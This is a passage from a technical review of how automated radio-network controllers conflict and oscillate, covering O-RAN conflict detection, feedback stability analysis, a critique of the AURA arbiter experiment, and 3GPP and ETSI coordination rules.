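The method assumes that such effects are small, and Brach del Prever and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may fall when controllers respond strongly to each other. It would have difficulty with the handover optimizer in the SOCRATES experiment, which chose each step based on the results of the last. The prediction also assumes that each new command replaces the previous one, so it does not apply directly to controllers that change different settings.

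### In operation: KPIs and lookup tables

An operator can also check a controller's proposed changes before they take effect. In COMIX, the operator records in advance which settings each xApp changes and which KPIs those settings affect. The detector first looks for xApps that change the same setting, then for xApps whose settings affect the same KPI. This finds direct and indirect conflicts, but Giannopoulos and colleagues say implicit ones are detectable only after a KPI has unexpectedly got worse.

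Wadud and colleagues describe a system for that later stage. A monitor compares each KPI with its target. When one misses its target, the system looks up the most recently changed setting and the xApp that changed it. Three tables then show which xApps control each setting, which settings affect each KPI and which xApps are responsible for each KPI.

Their rule-based classifier uses these tables to label the event. If the xApp that made the change is the only one responsible for the KPI, there is no conflict. Otherwise, the label depends on whether the setting is known to affect the KPI. If it is, the conflict is direct when some xApp both controls the setting and is responsible for the KPI, and indirect when no xApp does both. If it is not, the classifier reports an implicit conflict only when no xApp controls the setting.

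These rules do not quite match the paper's own definitions. Under them, an xApp can cause a "direct" conflict by changing a setting that it alone controls, if it shares responsibility for the KPI with another xApp. In the earlier example of implicit conflict, the energy-saving xApp controls transmit power, so the classifier would report no conflict unless the tables already link power to the affected KPI.

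Patterns over time can also point to a conflict. ETSI treats a measurement that keeps flipping between two values as a sign of an action conflict, and KPIs that swing together as a sign of a metric-value conflict. Each loop may monitor only its own KPI, so detecting the second pattern requires a component that monitors both. Nokia also proposed that a loop should share its latest action and the changes in settings and KPIs it can tolerate. Another loop working on the same equipment could then report when those limits are crossed.

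### Finding the missing links

All of these methods depend on knowing which settings affect which KPIs. An engineer can list these links for a few controllers, but a network has thousands of settings, and an implicit conflict is by definition missing from the list.

Machine learning may fill some of the gaps. Brach del Prever and colleagues point to work by Zolghadr and colleagues that uses a graph neural network to learn and reconstruct the conflict graph from data. A graph neural network is a model for linked items that builds its description of each item partly from the descriptions of its neighbours. In principle, this kind of method can turn an implicit conflict into an indirect one before anyone has worked out the physics behind it.

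Brach del Prever and colleagues describe an explainable machine learning method by Sharma and colleagues that first identifies the settings that influence particular KPIs, then uses causal graphs to estimate the average effect of conflicting actions on those KPIs. An engineer can check such an explanation against knowledge of the network more easily than a bare label from a classifier. However, the method is a statistical analysis done before deployment, and Brach del Prever and colleagues say it shares the drawbacks of PACIFISTA's profiles.

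### Rules against learned classifiers

Wadud and colleagues argue that rule-based classification becomes impractical as networks grow. For 20 xApps that each touch five shared settings, they count about 10,000 possible interactions to check. To compare the alternatives, they generated artificial networks with 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 xApps and simulated a million time steps for each.

An artificial network with 5 xApps has 12 settings and 6 KPIs, and one with 50 xApps has 125 settings and about 62 KPIs. Each xApp gets its own setting and KPI, and the generator distributes some of the others among the xApps at random. The simulation changes one setting at a time by a random amount and recalculates the affected KPIs from a bell-shaped curve. When a KPI misses its target, the rule-based classifier supplies the label.

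The researchers then trained two graph neural networks and a Bi-LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, on the labelled data. One of the graph neural networks was also trained on artificial examples of the rarer conflict types.

Accuracy never fell below 95.7%, but this overstates performance because at most 10% of the events were conflicts. With 10 xApps and a medium rate of conflict, the plain graph network was 97.0% accurate, while always answering "no conflict" would have scored 93 to 95%. The network's macro-averaged F1 score, which penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms and gives each conflict type equal weight however rare it is, was 66.6%. The network with the extra examples scored at least 99.7% on the same measure in every test.

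The rule-based classifier scored 100% because the experiment used its output as the correct answers. The experiment shows that a neural network can learn to imitate the rules, that rare conflict types make this harder and that extra examples help. It cannot show that the networks recognize real conflicts better than the rules do, because a network that correctly labels an event the rules mislabeled is marked wrong.

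The artificial data also leave out much of what makes diagnosis difficult. Only one setting changes at a time and its effect is immediate, so the latest change is much more likely to be the cause of a problem than it would be in a working network.

A second test used a radio simulation of central Dublin, with 13 cells and 117 phones, that ran an energy-saving xApp and a handover xApp. The rules took 0.41 milliseconds per classification and the neural networks took about 0.12. Both are far below the 10 milliseconds of the fastest xApp loops, so the difference would matter only when classifying many events at once. The simulation was more realistic, but the labels again came from the rules. The data contained only "direct" and "no conflict" labels, so the test did not cover the harder types, which are the main reason to want a learned classifier.

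### Stale profiles and unexplained KPI drops

PACIFISTA profiles each controller once, when it enters the catalogue. A controller that keeps learning after installation may gradually stop matching its profile, and a vendor's update can cause the same mismatch suddenly. Brach del Prever and colleagues recommend profiling a controller again when many of its decisions fall outside the expected distribution. That would catch some of these changes, but only after the controller had begun to behave differently on the live network. The unusual decisions might also be a response to another controller, in which case profiling the first controller alone would not reproduce them.

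Testing controllers together would help, and PACIFISTA allows it by treating a group as one "virtual" controller. But 20 controllers form 190 pairs, each pair needs testing under every operating condition, and changing one controller makes the results for its 19 pairs out of date.

Monitoring the live network avoids stale profiles, but the operator still has to work out why a KPI has dropped. ETSI warns that when two loops act close together, their effects add up and neither loop can isolate its own effect. Wadud and colleagues describe a similar problem with delays, since a small change in power may cause handovers to fail seconds later. By then another controller may have changed something else, and a system that looks up the latest change will identify the wrong cause.

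The 3GPP specification has partial remedies. It provides for a history of each setting's values that identifies who made each change. A loop can announce an action and the time by which its effect should appear, and the affected loops then rate the result from 0 to 10. The history narrows down which controllers could be responsible, but the ratings depend on KPIs that may have moved for other reasons, such as a change in traffic. Reversing one change at a time would give stronger evidence, but for a handover setting that could mean preventing the other controllers from making changes for several minutes.

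## Why do controllers oscillate, and what stops it?

Suppose a cell's load is 10 points above its target, and a controller measures this error and corrects a fraction *k* of it at every step. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − *k*. With *k* = 1.2, the controller overcorrects slightly, so the error goes from 10 to −2 to 0.4 and keeps shrinking. Now suppose the operator installs a second copy of the controller. Both copies measure an error of 10 and each subtracts 12, which leaves −14. Each then adds 16.8, and the error becomes 19.6.

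With two copies, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 2*k*, so the error shrinks only if 1 − 2*k* is between −1 and 1. A single controller works when *k* is between 0 and 2, but a pair needs *k* below 1, and *n* copies need *k* below 2/*n*. Each of the two controllers would pass a test on its own, and checking them for incompatible targets would not reveal the problem, because they have the same goal and read the same accurate measurement.

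The operator could halve *k*, but would have to adjust it again whenever the number of controllers changed. Or the controllers could take turns, each measuring the error only after the previous correction has taken effect. The error then goes 10, −2, 0.4 again, however many controllers there are.

### Different targets and old measurements

Controllers with different targets keep oscillating even if they take turns. If one moves a setting to 20 and the other moves it to 30, the setting alternates between 20 and 30 for as long as both are running. Smaller corrections narrow the swing but do not stop it. When each controller corrects half of its error, the setting eventually alternates between about 23.3 and 26.7, and neither controller reaches its target.

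Brach del Prever and colleagues note that two opposed xApps can make a setting oscillate if they act equally often. If one acts far more often, the oscillation almost disappears, because the other has little influence.

Old measurements can make even a single controller unstable. Suppose the controller with *k* = 1.2 reads the error from one step earlier. It subtracts 12, still reads 10 at the next step and subtracts another 12. The error goes 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1, and the swings keep growing. The delay lowers the limit on *k* from 2 to 1, and with two such controllers the limit for each is 0.5.

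The same thing happens when a controller corrects continuously. Its response time is the time it would need, without delay, to remove about 63% of an error. According to *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020), the error can fade without swinging if the delay is at most about 0.37 response times. Between 0.37 and about 1.57, the error swings back and forth but dies away, and beyond 1.57 the swings grow.

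A slower controller can therefore tolerate a longer delay, but not in every system. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) gives an example of a quantity that grows by itself and that no linear feedback can stabilize once the delay passes a threshold.

In O-RAN, part of the delay comes after the network has accepted a command. *SoK* (2026), a paper on decision programs in network control loops, distinguishes the acknowledgement of a control message from the later change in the measurements. A controller that treats the acknowledgement as proof that the command has taken effect will read an old KPI and correct the same error twice.

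Whether a loop oscillates depends on the shape of the delay as well as its length. Bernard (2009), in *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops*, showed for a linear system that a loop that is stable with one fixed delay is also stable when the delay is spread around the same average. A KPI that responds gradually is therefore less likely to cause oscillation than one that responds all at once after the same average wait.

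### Loops that are stable alone and unstable together

Combes, Altman and Altman (2012), in *Coordination of autonomic functionalities in communications networks*, extended this kind of analysis to many SON functions that control different settings. Each function *i* adjusts one setting, *θᵢ*, at a rate that depends on how far its KPI is from target. The KPI may also depend on the other functions' settings. Close to an operating point *θ\** at which every KPI is on target, a linear approximation describes the whole system:

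*dθ/dt = A(θ − θ\*)*

The entry *Aᵢⱼ* of the matrix *A* is the effect of setting *j* on the rate at which function *i* changes its own setting. Function *i* is stable alone if *Aᵢᵢ* is negative, because it then pushes its own errors back towards zero. The functions are stable together only if every eigenvalue of *A* has a negative real part. The real part of each eigenvalue is the rate at which one combination of errors grows, or shrinks if it is negative.

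For two functions that are each stable alone, the condition reduces to

*A₁₁A₂₂ > A₁₂A₂₁*

Suppose each function's effect on its own setting is −1 and each cross-effect is 2. If both settings are one unit too high, each function pushes its own setting down at a rate of 1, but the other function's error pushes it up at a rate of 2, so both settings keep rising. This is a runaway rather than an oscillation. In this model, if two functions are each stable alone, their errors can grow only as a runaway. A growing oscillation needs a delay, corrections made in steps, or at least three functions.

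Combes and colleagues applied the condition to a single simulated base station with two functions. One was meant to hold the risk of slow connections at a target by adjusting how much radio capacity the station used. The other was meant to hold download times at a target by adjusting how readily the station turned away new users. The pair was unstable over a large range of operating points.

Another test used 12 stations placed 500 metres apart, all with the same power-control function. Each station adjusted its transmit power so that 80% of its neighbours' users would get a minimum data rate. There was a power level at which all 12 would have met their targets, but the system drifted away from it. When stations were placed randomly, the share of unstable networks rose quickly towards 100% as the stations got closer together, presumably because close neighbours affect each other more.

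Tall, Combes and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed coordination of self-organizing mechanisms in communication networks*, stabilized such systems with a coordination matrix, *C*. Each function reacts to a weighted sum of several functions' errors instead of only its own, and each row of *C* holds the weights for one function. The system then follows *CA* instead of *A*. The ideal choice is *C = −A⁻¹*, which makes every error shrink at the same rate without disturbing the others, but it may require data from stations that have no link between them. Tall and colleagues therefore look for the closest matrix that the network can use:

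*minimize ‖C + A⁻¹‖ subject to (CA)ᵀ + CA ≺ 0 and C ∈ 𝒞*

The set *𝒞* contains the matrices that use only available links. The other condition requires the matrix *(CA)ᵀ + CA* to be negative definite, so the overall distance from *θ\** shrinks at every moment. The optimization problem is convex, so standard software can find the best answer quickly without getting stuck at a local optimum. A central server solves it in advance and sends each function its row.

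Tall and colleagues also proved that multiplying each function's reaction by a suitable constant is always enough to stabilize two functions, so they don't need to exchange data. But the constant may be negative, which reverses the function's reactions. In the runaway example, multiplying one function's reactions by −½ stabilizes the pair, but if the other function were then switched off, the reversed one would push its own setting further and further from the target.

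In a simulation with 19 cells, Tall and colleagues ran three functions in each of the seven central stations to balance load, limit the share of rejected users and maintain coverage. Without coordination, the coverage figure for the busiest station went to one extreme and the figures for the others went to the opposite extreme. With coordination, the network balanced its loads in under 10 minutes, but not every station reached its coverage target. Giving coverage 20 times more weight brought it closer to target but unbalanced the loads. The coordination matrix can make the system stable, but the operator still has to choose which target to sacrifice.

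The method also needs a good estimate of *A*. An operator can get one by making small changes to the settings and measuring the effects. These effects vary with traffic, so Tall and colleagues suggest keeping a separate estimate for each hour of the day. The guarantee holds only near the chosen operating point. The model also includes no delay and assumes that each function reacts in proportion to its error, which an opaque neural network from another vendor may not do.

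### Rules that need no model of the network

*Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) names three obstacles to formal stability guarantees in O-RAN: controllers work at several speeds, have only a partial view of the network and face random changes in it. It suggests substitutes, including limits on how often a controller may make changes, how large those changes may be and how much of the network they may affect. Engineers in other industries have used similar limits for decades.

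One such rule is to make interacting loops run at very different speeds. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) explains it for industrial plants in which a slow loop sets the targets of a fast one. Speed here means response time, not how often a controller acts. The fast loop covers 63% of the distance to a new target after one response time and 98% after four. If the slow loop's response time is at least four times as long, the fast loop has practically finished before the slow one makes its next change.

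The factor of four also follows from a simple model of the two loops. With response times *τ₁* for the slow loop and *τ₂* for the fast one, the behaviour depends on the solutions of

*τ₁τ₂s² + τ₁s + 1 = 0*

These are real numbers only if *τ₁/τ₂* is at least 4, and real values mean no oscillation. Skogestad recommends a ratio between 4 and 10, because loops can change speed when conditions change, and warns that loops start to resonate at ratios of about 3 or less. McMillan's *Five Rules* calls for more than a factor of five between coupled loops. These ratios multiply across layers. If the bottom of four layers responds in one second and each layer is 10 times slower than the one below, the top layer takes nearly 17 minutes.

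The rule suits an rApp that sets targets for an xApp. It is less useful for two xApps on the same platform, because both may need to react within a second. It also does not resolve a conflict between controllers. The SOCRATES load balancer acted 60 times as often as the handover optimizer, and their interaction still made handovers worse.

A dwell time is the minimum wait between changes to the same setting, and it enforces the turn-taking that stopped the two identical controllers from oscillating. It has to be longer than the delay in the loop, so that the next controller measures the effect of the last change before making its own.

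The mathematics comes from the study of switched systems, which jump from one mode of behaviour to another. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) credits Morse and Hespanha with developing the idea of dwell time, a minimum time between switches. The related idea of average dwell time allows some quick switches as long as switching is slow enough on average. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) explains that each switch can add a disturbance, but if every mode is stable, slow switching gives the disturbance time to die away before the next switch. According to a theorem in the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024), a long enough dwell time always exists for linear systems whose modes are all stable.

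However, the modes in that theorem all settle at the same point. Controllers with targets of 20 and 30 settle at different points, so a dwell time of 8 seconds would only slow the changes from one every second to one every 8 seconds. It would also delay an urgent correction.

A deadband can end this back-and-forth. If each controller takes no action within 6 units of its target, one accepts any value from 14 to 26 and the other any value from 24 to 36. Both leave the setting alone between 24 and 26. Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN*, give the general condition for two controllers that monitor the same KPI, with targets *r₁* and *r₂* and tolerances *δ₁* and *δ₂*:

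*|r₁ − r₂| ≤ δ₁ + δ₂*

With more than two controllers, checking every pair is enough, because if every two ranges on a line overlap, some point lies in all of them. Zolghadr and colleagues propose letting controllers share a setting when they pass this test, and giving one of them priority when they don't.

The researchers simulated a single 4G cell in which one controller added PRBs to raise throughput and another removed them to save energy. Each controller accepted throughput within 10 megabits per second of its target, so the condition allows targets up to 20 apart. The researchers measured how far throughput fell outside each controller's range, as a percentage of the nearest limit, and averaged this over time and over both controllers. This average stayed below 0.2% with targets up to 17 apart, but rose to about 5.8% between 18 and 20, even though the ranges still overlapped. The cell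 could use only 6, 15, 25, 50, 75 or 100 PRBs, and none of these produced a throughput in the narrow overlap.

Too little traffic can also keep controllers from reaching a range that both accept. In another test, both controllers would accept 37 to 52 megabits per second, but 30 users who each needed 1 megabit per second could not generate that much traffic. With 50 users, the average violation was about 0.2% under shared control and about 4% when one controller had priority. This result is a good reason not to suppress a controller merely because it shares a setting with another. But the test requires the operator to know each controller's target and tolerance, and a neural network may have no explicit value for either.

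### AURA: two agents and an arbiter

In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) combined a dwell time, a deadband, and a check on resource limits in an arbiter called AURA. They tested it on working 5G software with one cell and two phones. The radio link was simulated, and everything ran on one server. The cell had 51 physical resource blocks (PRBs), and each phone had its own slice. The latency slice was supposed to deliver data within 18 milliseconds, and the throughput slice needed at least 8 megabits per second.

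The shared state consisted of a PRB quota for each of the two slices and a cap on the total. The quotas started at 22 for the latency slice and 18 for the throughput slice, and the cap started at 48. If the quotas added up to more than the cap, the base station scaled them all down. The researchers had to write this enforcement themselves because the existing software acknowledged slice commands without carrying them out. In a separate test, raising one phone's quota from 13 to 38 PRBs increased its throughput from 17.0 to 43.1 megabits per second, so the new control worked.

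Two rApps, which the paper calls agents, acted every 5 seconds in steps of 2 PRBs:

- The latency agent raised the latency slice's quota when the delay exceeded 18 milliseconds and the throughput slice's quota when throughput fell below 8 megabits per second. When both slices were comfortably within their targets, it moved the quotas back towards their normal values.
- The energy agent lowered the cap when the cell used less than 72% of it and raised the cap when use exceeded 92%.

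Both agents followed fixed rules. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang kept the rules simple so that any instability would come from the agents' interaction and not from a complicated controller. The experiment therefore did not test learned agents, although the paper is about autonomous AI.

With AURA switched on, an agent submits a proposal that states its intended change. The arbiter accepts the proposal only if it passes three checks:

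1. Feasibility: the quotas must fit under the cap, the cap must not exceed the cell's 51 PRBs, and the latency slice must keep a minimum quota.
2. Dwell time: nobody has changed the same number in the last 8 seconds.
3. Deadband: the change is at least 1 PRB.

If proposals conflict in the same decision window, the arbiter puts those that restore a violated service target first, then those that improve throughput, then those that save energy. When a proposal fails a check, the arbiter reports which one to the agent that made it.

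The researchers set the dwell time at 8 seconds so that it would exceed the loop delay, which they estimated at about 7 seconds. Most of that estimate is the 5 seconds between an agent's decisions, while the median time to enforce a change was only 0.265 seconds. Faster enforcement would therefore hardly shorten the dwell time, although the researchers call enforcement the bottleneck.

### The two propositions

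The paper's mathematical case for AURA consists of two propositions, both with short proof sketches. Proposition 1 concerns the agents without an arbiter. It assumes an operating point where the latency and energy targets are both just met, and a gain above 1 around the loop, so that a small change in the cap comes back larger after both agents have responded. If the agents also act on delayed measurements, the operating point is unstable and the system enters a limit cycle, a repeating swing that sustains itself. The size of the swing is at least

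*step size × ⌈loop delay / time between actions⌉*

where the brackets mean rounding up. With the values in the experiment, this is 2 × ⌈7/5⌉ = 4 PRBs.

In the sketch, an agent keeps stepping in the same direction until its earlier steps show up in the measurements, so it overshoots, and the gain then amplifies the overshoot. The quotas and the cap have limits and move in fixed steps, so the system has finitely many states. Because it also follows fixed rules, it must eventually repeat itself. The sketch's conclusion is that it repeats a cycle of more than one state, because the operating point is unstable.

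That conclusion does not follow, because the argument shows only that the system will not settle at the unstable operating point. It could still settle somewhere else. For example, the latency quota might reach its upper limit and the cap its lower limit, leaving neither agent able to push further. The finite-state argument does not rule this out either, since staying in one state forever also counts as repeating.

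The paper's account of the agents makes such an ending quite plausible. When the cap falls, the latency agent raises its quota, which leads the energy agent to lower the cap again. Each reaction reinforces the other, as in the two-function runaway, so the loop pushes towards a limit. Bernard describes oscillation as typical of negative feedback, in which a change comes back with the opposite sign. The latency agent can also reduce quotas and the energy agent can raise the cap, which could bring the system back, but the proof sketch does not use these rules. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang leave the complete proof to a longer version of the paper.

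According to Proposition 2, a system of agents with AURA makes only finitely many changes and stops at or near a feasible state if the dwell time is longer than the loop delay and the deadband is no larger than an agent's step. The dwell time ensures that each agent has measured the effects of earlier changes to a number before changing it again. According to the proof sketch, every accepted change improves the most important unmet target without harming a more important one, because the arbiter would reject a harmful change as infeasible.

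However, the feasibility check only counts PRBs and does not test latency or throughput. Suppose the latency agent lowers its quota when delays are short, which makes delays too long, and then raises it again. Both changes can pass all three checks, and the agent can repeat them indefinitely. A wide enough margin in the agent's own rules would prevent this, but the arbiter does not require one. The guarantee therefore depends partly on how the agents behave, although AURA is supposed to work without that information.

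### Did the agents destabilize each other?

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang compared four arrangements: fixed settings, the latency agent alone, both agents without an arbiter, and both agents with AURA. They tested each arrangement in five 6-minute runs. Each run began with a minute of traffic at 15 megabits per second per phone. Traffic to the latency slice then twice rose to 22 for 90 seconds and returned to 15 for a minute.

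The table shows how far the latency slice's quota and the cap moved, in PRBs, averaged over the five runs.

| Arrangement | Quota, whole run | Quota, after 40 s | Cap, whole run | Cap, after 40 s | Cap, second load cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Latency agent alone | 26.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Both, no arbiter | 11.8 | 10.4 | 18.8 | 8.4 | 2.0 |
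| Both, with AURA | 4.4 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The paper's central claim is that the agents destabilize the cell together but not separately. Its main evidence is that the cap moved when both agents ran and stayed still when the latency agent ran alone. But the latency agent cannot change the cap, so the cap could not have moved in those runs. The energy agent can change it, but the researchers never ran that agent alone, even though the paper reports zero movement "whenever either agent runs alone". The energy agent might have moved the cap just as much by itself in response to the changing traffic.

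The quota results point the other way. The latency agent moved its quota by 26.0 PRBs when it ran alone and by only 11.8 when the energy agent was also running. A rise of 26 from the starting value of 22 would take the quota to its cap of 48, so the latency agent may simply have reached that limit when it ran alone.

The results also do not look much like a limit cycle. In the second load cycle, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 PRBs in the five runs without an arbiter. Only one of these reaches the minimum of 4 from Proposition 1, and a movement of 2 is a single step by the energy agent. The paper does not report how much the quota moved then, so it may have swung more. But a self-sustaining cycle should be about as large in the second load cycle as in the first, and the cap had largely settled by the second. Some movement would also be a normal response to the changing traffic.

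### What the arbiter changed

The next table shows the percentage of measurement periods in which each slice missed its target.

| Slice and period | Fixed settings | Latency agent alone | Both, no arbiter | Both, with AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latency slice, whole run | 82.8 | 81.7 | 84.5 | 92.9 |
| Latency slice, high load | 82.2 | 80.6 | 85.6 | 92.2 |
| Throughput slice, whole run | 0.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 | 0.3 |
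| Throughput slice, high load | 0.0 | 54.4 | 46.7 | 0.6 |

With both agents running, the AURA arbiter cut how often the throughput slice missed its target from 40.2% of the time to 0.3%. Without the arbiter, the latency agent alone caused misses 55.0% of the time, so adding the energy agent reduced them. The likely cause is that nothing stopped the latency agent from claiming so many PRBs that the base station had to scale down the throughput slice's share.

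The arbiter's rejections support this explanation. Over five runs it rejected 548 proposals, 537 (98%) for feasibility and 11 for dwell time. The deadband rejected none, since every step was 2 PRBs and the threshold was 1. Most of the benefit may therefore come from a simple rule that the quotas must fit under the cap.

The counts do not show how much the dwell time contributes, because a proposal that failed both checks may have been counted only as infeasible. Removing the dwell time while keeping the feasibility check would show this, but the researchers did not try it. They attribute the infeasible proposals mainly to the energy agent's attempts to lower the cap. The published counts cannot confirm that, because they are broken down by check rather than by agent, and a latency agent requesting more than the cap allows would fail the same check.

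The paper reports that AURA reduced recurring movements by more than a factor of 10, from 8.4 PRBs to 0.4. Those figures cover everything after the first 40 seconds, including the first load cycle. The second load cycle is the better test of whether the problem recurs, and there AURA reduced them from 2.0 PRBs to 0.4, a factor of five. The 0.4 corresponds to a single 2-PRB step in one of the five runs.

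The latency slice did worse with AURA than in any other arrangement, missing its target 92.9% of the time. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang investigated by running the cell with fixed settings close to the ones AURA had settled on, and the slice still missed its target 87.0% of the time. The remaining difference of about 6 percentage points is unexplained, and some of it may be chance because each arrangement had five runs.

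The 18-millisecond target was also a poor fit for the testbed. The simulated radio alone caused so much delay that the latency slice missed its target more than 80% of the time in every arrangement. For most of each run, the latency agent kept requesting more PRBs, but they hardly helped. The slice missed its target 81.7% of the time when that agent ran alone and gave it many more PRBs, compared with 82.8% under fixed settings. Proposition 1 assumes that the agent can meet its target with a large enough quota, but there was little sign of that in the experiment.

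AURA typically settled at quotas of 26 PRBs for the latency slice and 18 for the throughput slice, which add up exactly to the cap of 44. The latency agent then cannot raise a quota and the energy agent cannot lower the cap, so the system is stable, but 7 of the cell's 51 PRBs go unused. Giving latency proposals priority does not help, because the latency agent cannot raise the cap. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang propose letting an agent request a higher quota and a higher cap in one change, which the arbiter would accept or reject as a whole.

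## What have the standards bodies prescribed?

An arbiter such as AURA can work only if every controller submits its changes in a form the arbiter can process. Competing vendors are unlikely to agree on a form by themselves, so standards bodies have to set one. 3GPP wrote coordination rules for 4G and a much longer set for 5G, and the O-RAN Alliance has been publishing studies for its own platforms since 2024. These documents contain no measurements, and their publication does not show that any operator follows them.

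### The 4G coordinator

3GPP calls its arbiter the SON Coordination Function. A vendor can build it as a separate program, which suits large areas where some controllers run centrally and others run in the base stations. Within a smaller area, the vendor can build coordination into the controllers, which exchange information directly.

Suppose a load balancer wants to raise a handover offset. With a separate coordinator, the procedure is as follows:

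1. The load balancer asks for permission. Its request can name the setting, the current and proposed values, and the target that justifies the change. It can also give an "impact time", during which nobody should interfere with the setting, and an "impact area", meaning the other parts of the network that the change may affect.
2. The coordinator checks a policy, prepared in advance, that identifies which controllers may conflict with the load balancer. It can also consider the controllers' priorities, the state of the cells and the likely effect on KPIs.
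3. The coordinator confirms, suspends or rejects the request. It can also respond in other ways, such as by setting a particular value.
4. If the change goes ahead, the coordinator receives a report of what changed and whether the action succeeded.
5. The coordinator may then block other controllers from changing the same setting for a specified time.

The impact time works like a dwell time that each controller proposes for itself. AURA applied the same wait to every change, but a 4G controller can request a longer wait if its changes take longer to show up in the KPIs. 3GPP sets no maximum, so the coordinator has to stop a badly designed controller from reserving a setting for hours.

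The block in the last step covers only the setting that changed, so a handover optimizer could still cancel the load balancer's work by raising the hysteresis. The coordinator can catch this only if somebody has already written into its policy that the two controllers conflict.

The request for permission is also optional. In 3GPP's wording, controllers "may ask" before they change "some specific configuration parameters".

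The rule is firmer when an engineer changes a setting through the management system while a controller is working on it. The controller must take the change into account and, where applicable, redo its analysis. The rule does not require it to keep the engineer's value, so an engineer who wants the value to stay needs a separate policy or has to switch the controller off.

### Policies for the operator to choose

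3GPP's *5.1 Requirements* gives five examples of policies that an operator could set for controllers that request conflicting values:

- giving some controllers priority over others
- assigning weights to the controllers' targets
- freezing a setting for a certain time
- preferring certain ranges of values
- having conflicts reported

If the operator sets no policy, the vendor's management software applies a default one. If the software does not resolve a conflict, the operator's own management system should be able to choose the values.

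The settings that 3GPP defined for these policies are narrower. When the coordinator is part of the vendor's software, the operator can choose between two policies, one based on priority and the other on the state of each cell. The operator can also set a minimum time, up to 24 hours, between changes to the handover trigger, which is the point at which phones change cells. But this limit applies only to changes by the handover optimizer, so a load balancer can move the same cell border in the meantime.

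Under the priority policy, the operator ranks the controllers in a list. The coordinator lets the higher-ranked controller act and suspends the lower-ranked one's request. It then checks the network again and either resumes or rejects the suspended request. 3GPP leaves the ranking of load balancing and handover optimization to the operator, but advises ranking handover optimization higher when the main aim is to fix bad handovers, and load balancing higher when capacity matters more.

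The policy based on cell state comes with worked examples, all with a controller that tries to use or change a cell, here called A, that already serves another purpose.

| Request | What is already happening at cell A | Suggested decision |
|---|---|---|
| Outage compensation wants A to cover for a failed cell | A is covering for a cell that is switched off to save energy | Check whether A can do both. If not, A may have to stop covering for the switched-off cell |
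| Outage compensation wants A to cover for a failed cell | The coverage optimizer is changing A's settings | Refuse |
| Energy saving wants A to cover for a cell about to switch off | A is covering for a failed cell | Check whether A can do both. If not, refuse |
| Energy saving wants A to cover for a cell about to switch off | The coverage optimizer is changing A's settings | Refuse |
| The coverage optimizer wants to change A's settings | A is covering for a failed cell | Refuse |

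Outage compensation takes precedence over energy saving regardless of which started first. Between outage compensation and the coverage optimizer, however, whichever started first keeps control of the cell. This is odd, because a coverage optimizer making a routine adjustment could prevent a neighbouring cell from filling the gap left by a failure. 3GPP notes that priorities may be combined with cell state, which would let an operator correct this.

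For weights, 3GPP provides a formula that scores the result of an optimization. For targets where lower is better, such as failure rates, it is

*score = Σ weight × (target − result)*

For targets where higher is better, the formula subtracts the target from the result instead. A higher total score is better. Suppose an operator wants at most 2% of handovers to fail and at most 5% of connection attempts to fail because of high load, with weights of 2 and 1. A network that exactly meets both targets scores 0. If load balancing then cuts connection failures to 2% but raises handover failures to 3%, the score is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 1. The score improves even though the network now misses its handover target, because beating one target can make up for missing another.

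### What the 4G rules leave open

3GPP calls prevention "hardly possible" in four cases. Two are the clash between load balancing and handover optimization and the three-way clash over one antenna. In the third, outage compensation clashes with energy saving alone, and in the fourth it clashes with a switched-off neighbour-list function. More generally, 3GPP says that no implementation can guarantee that it will prevent every conflict, so the coordinator also has to detect and resolve them.

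To detect conflicts, the coordinator can look for missed targets, worsening KPIs and "unacceptable oscillations in configuration parameters". 3GPP does not define how large or frequent an oscillation must be to count as unacceptable. When the coordinator finds a conflict, it can suspend a controller, stop or modify one of the controller's actions, or change the settings directly.

3GPP gives specific remedies for two of the four difficult cases and refers readers to the general procedure for the other two. If a cell that is covering for a switched-off cell fails, the switched-off cell must come back on. The function that maintains neighbour lists should monitor nearby outages and use them as a trigger to switch itself on again.

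The specification excludes the detailed algorithms of several controllers. It also excludes the contents of the default coordination policies, which the operator and vendor agree on. It does not explicitly exclude the coordinator's own decision algorithm, but it supplies little more than the ranking and the examples based on cell state. Two coordinators could therefore both follow the specification and give opposite answers to the same request.

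The coordination text has also changed little. 3GPP reissued the specification in 2024, but the last entry about coordination in its change history dates from June 2013.

### The 5G coordinator and where to put it

ETSI's *Management Aspects of Closed Control Loops* (2025), which contains 3GPP's newer list of conflict types, also sets out how to coordinate the loops. The arbiter is now called a coordination entity, and a vendor may build it as another control loop, an AI model or anything else that works. ETSI compares three ways of arranging it:

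- In distributed coordination, the loops exchange information directly and each makes its own changes to the network. ETSI warns that this can produce so many messages that they clog the system.
- In hierarchical coordination with distributed execution, the loops coordinate through the entity but still make their own changes.
- In hierarchical coordination and execution, the changes also go through the entity. ETSI objects that this concentrates too much responsibility in one place.

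ETSI recommends hierarchical coordination with distributed execution. It gives no figures to support its concern about message load, but if 20 loops all exchanged information directly, they would need 190 links, compared with 20 if each connected only to a central coordinator.

In the recommended arrangement, each loop has its own access to the network, so a loop that skips the coordinator or misinterprets its answer can still make its change. The specification does not discuss this weakness. The coordinator can lock a loop, but that stops all of the loop's work. If every change had to pass through the coordinator, it could block one change without stopping the loop's other work.

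### Before a loop acts

Each loop first registers its scope, meaning what it measures, controls and expects to affect. The coordinator compares these scopes and can divide the network among the loops by place, time, equipment or purpose. If two scopes overlap, the coordinator records a potential conflict and all parties monitor the results. The coordinator redraws the scopes only if the overlap causes harm.

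The coordinator can also control the order in which loops run. In ETSI's example, handover optimization runs after every round of energy saving. Each loop registers which others must run before it. The coordinator unlocks the loops in turn and sends each one information about what the previous loop did.

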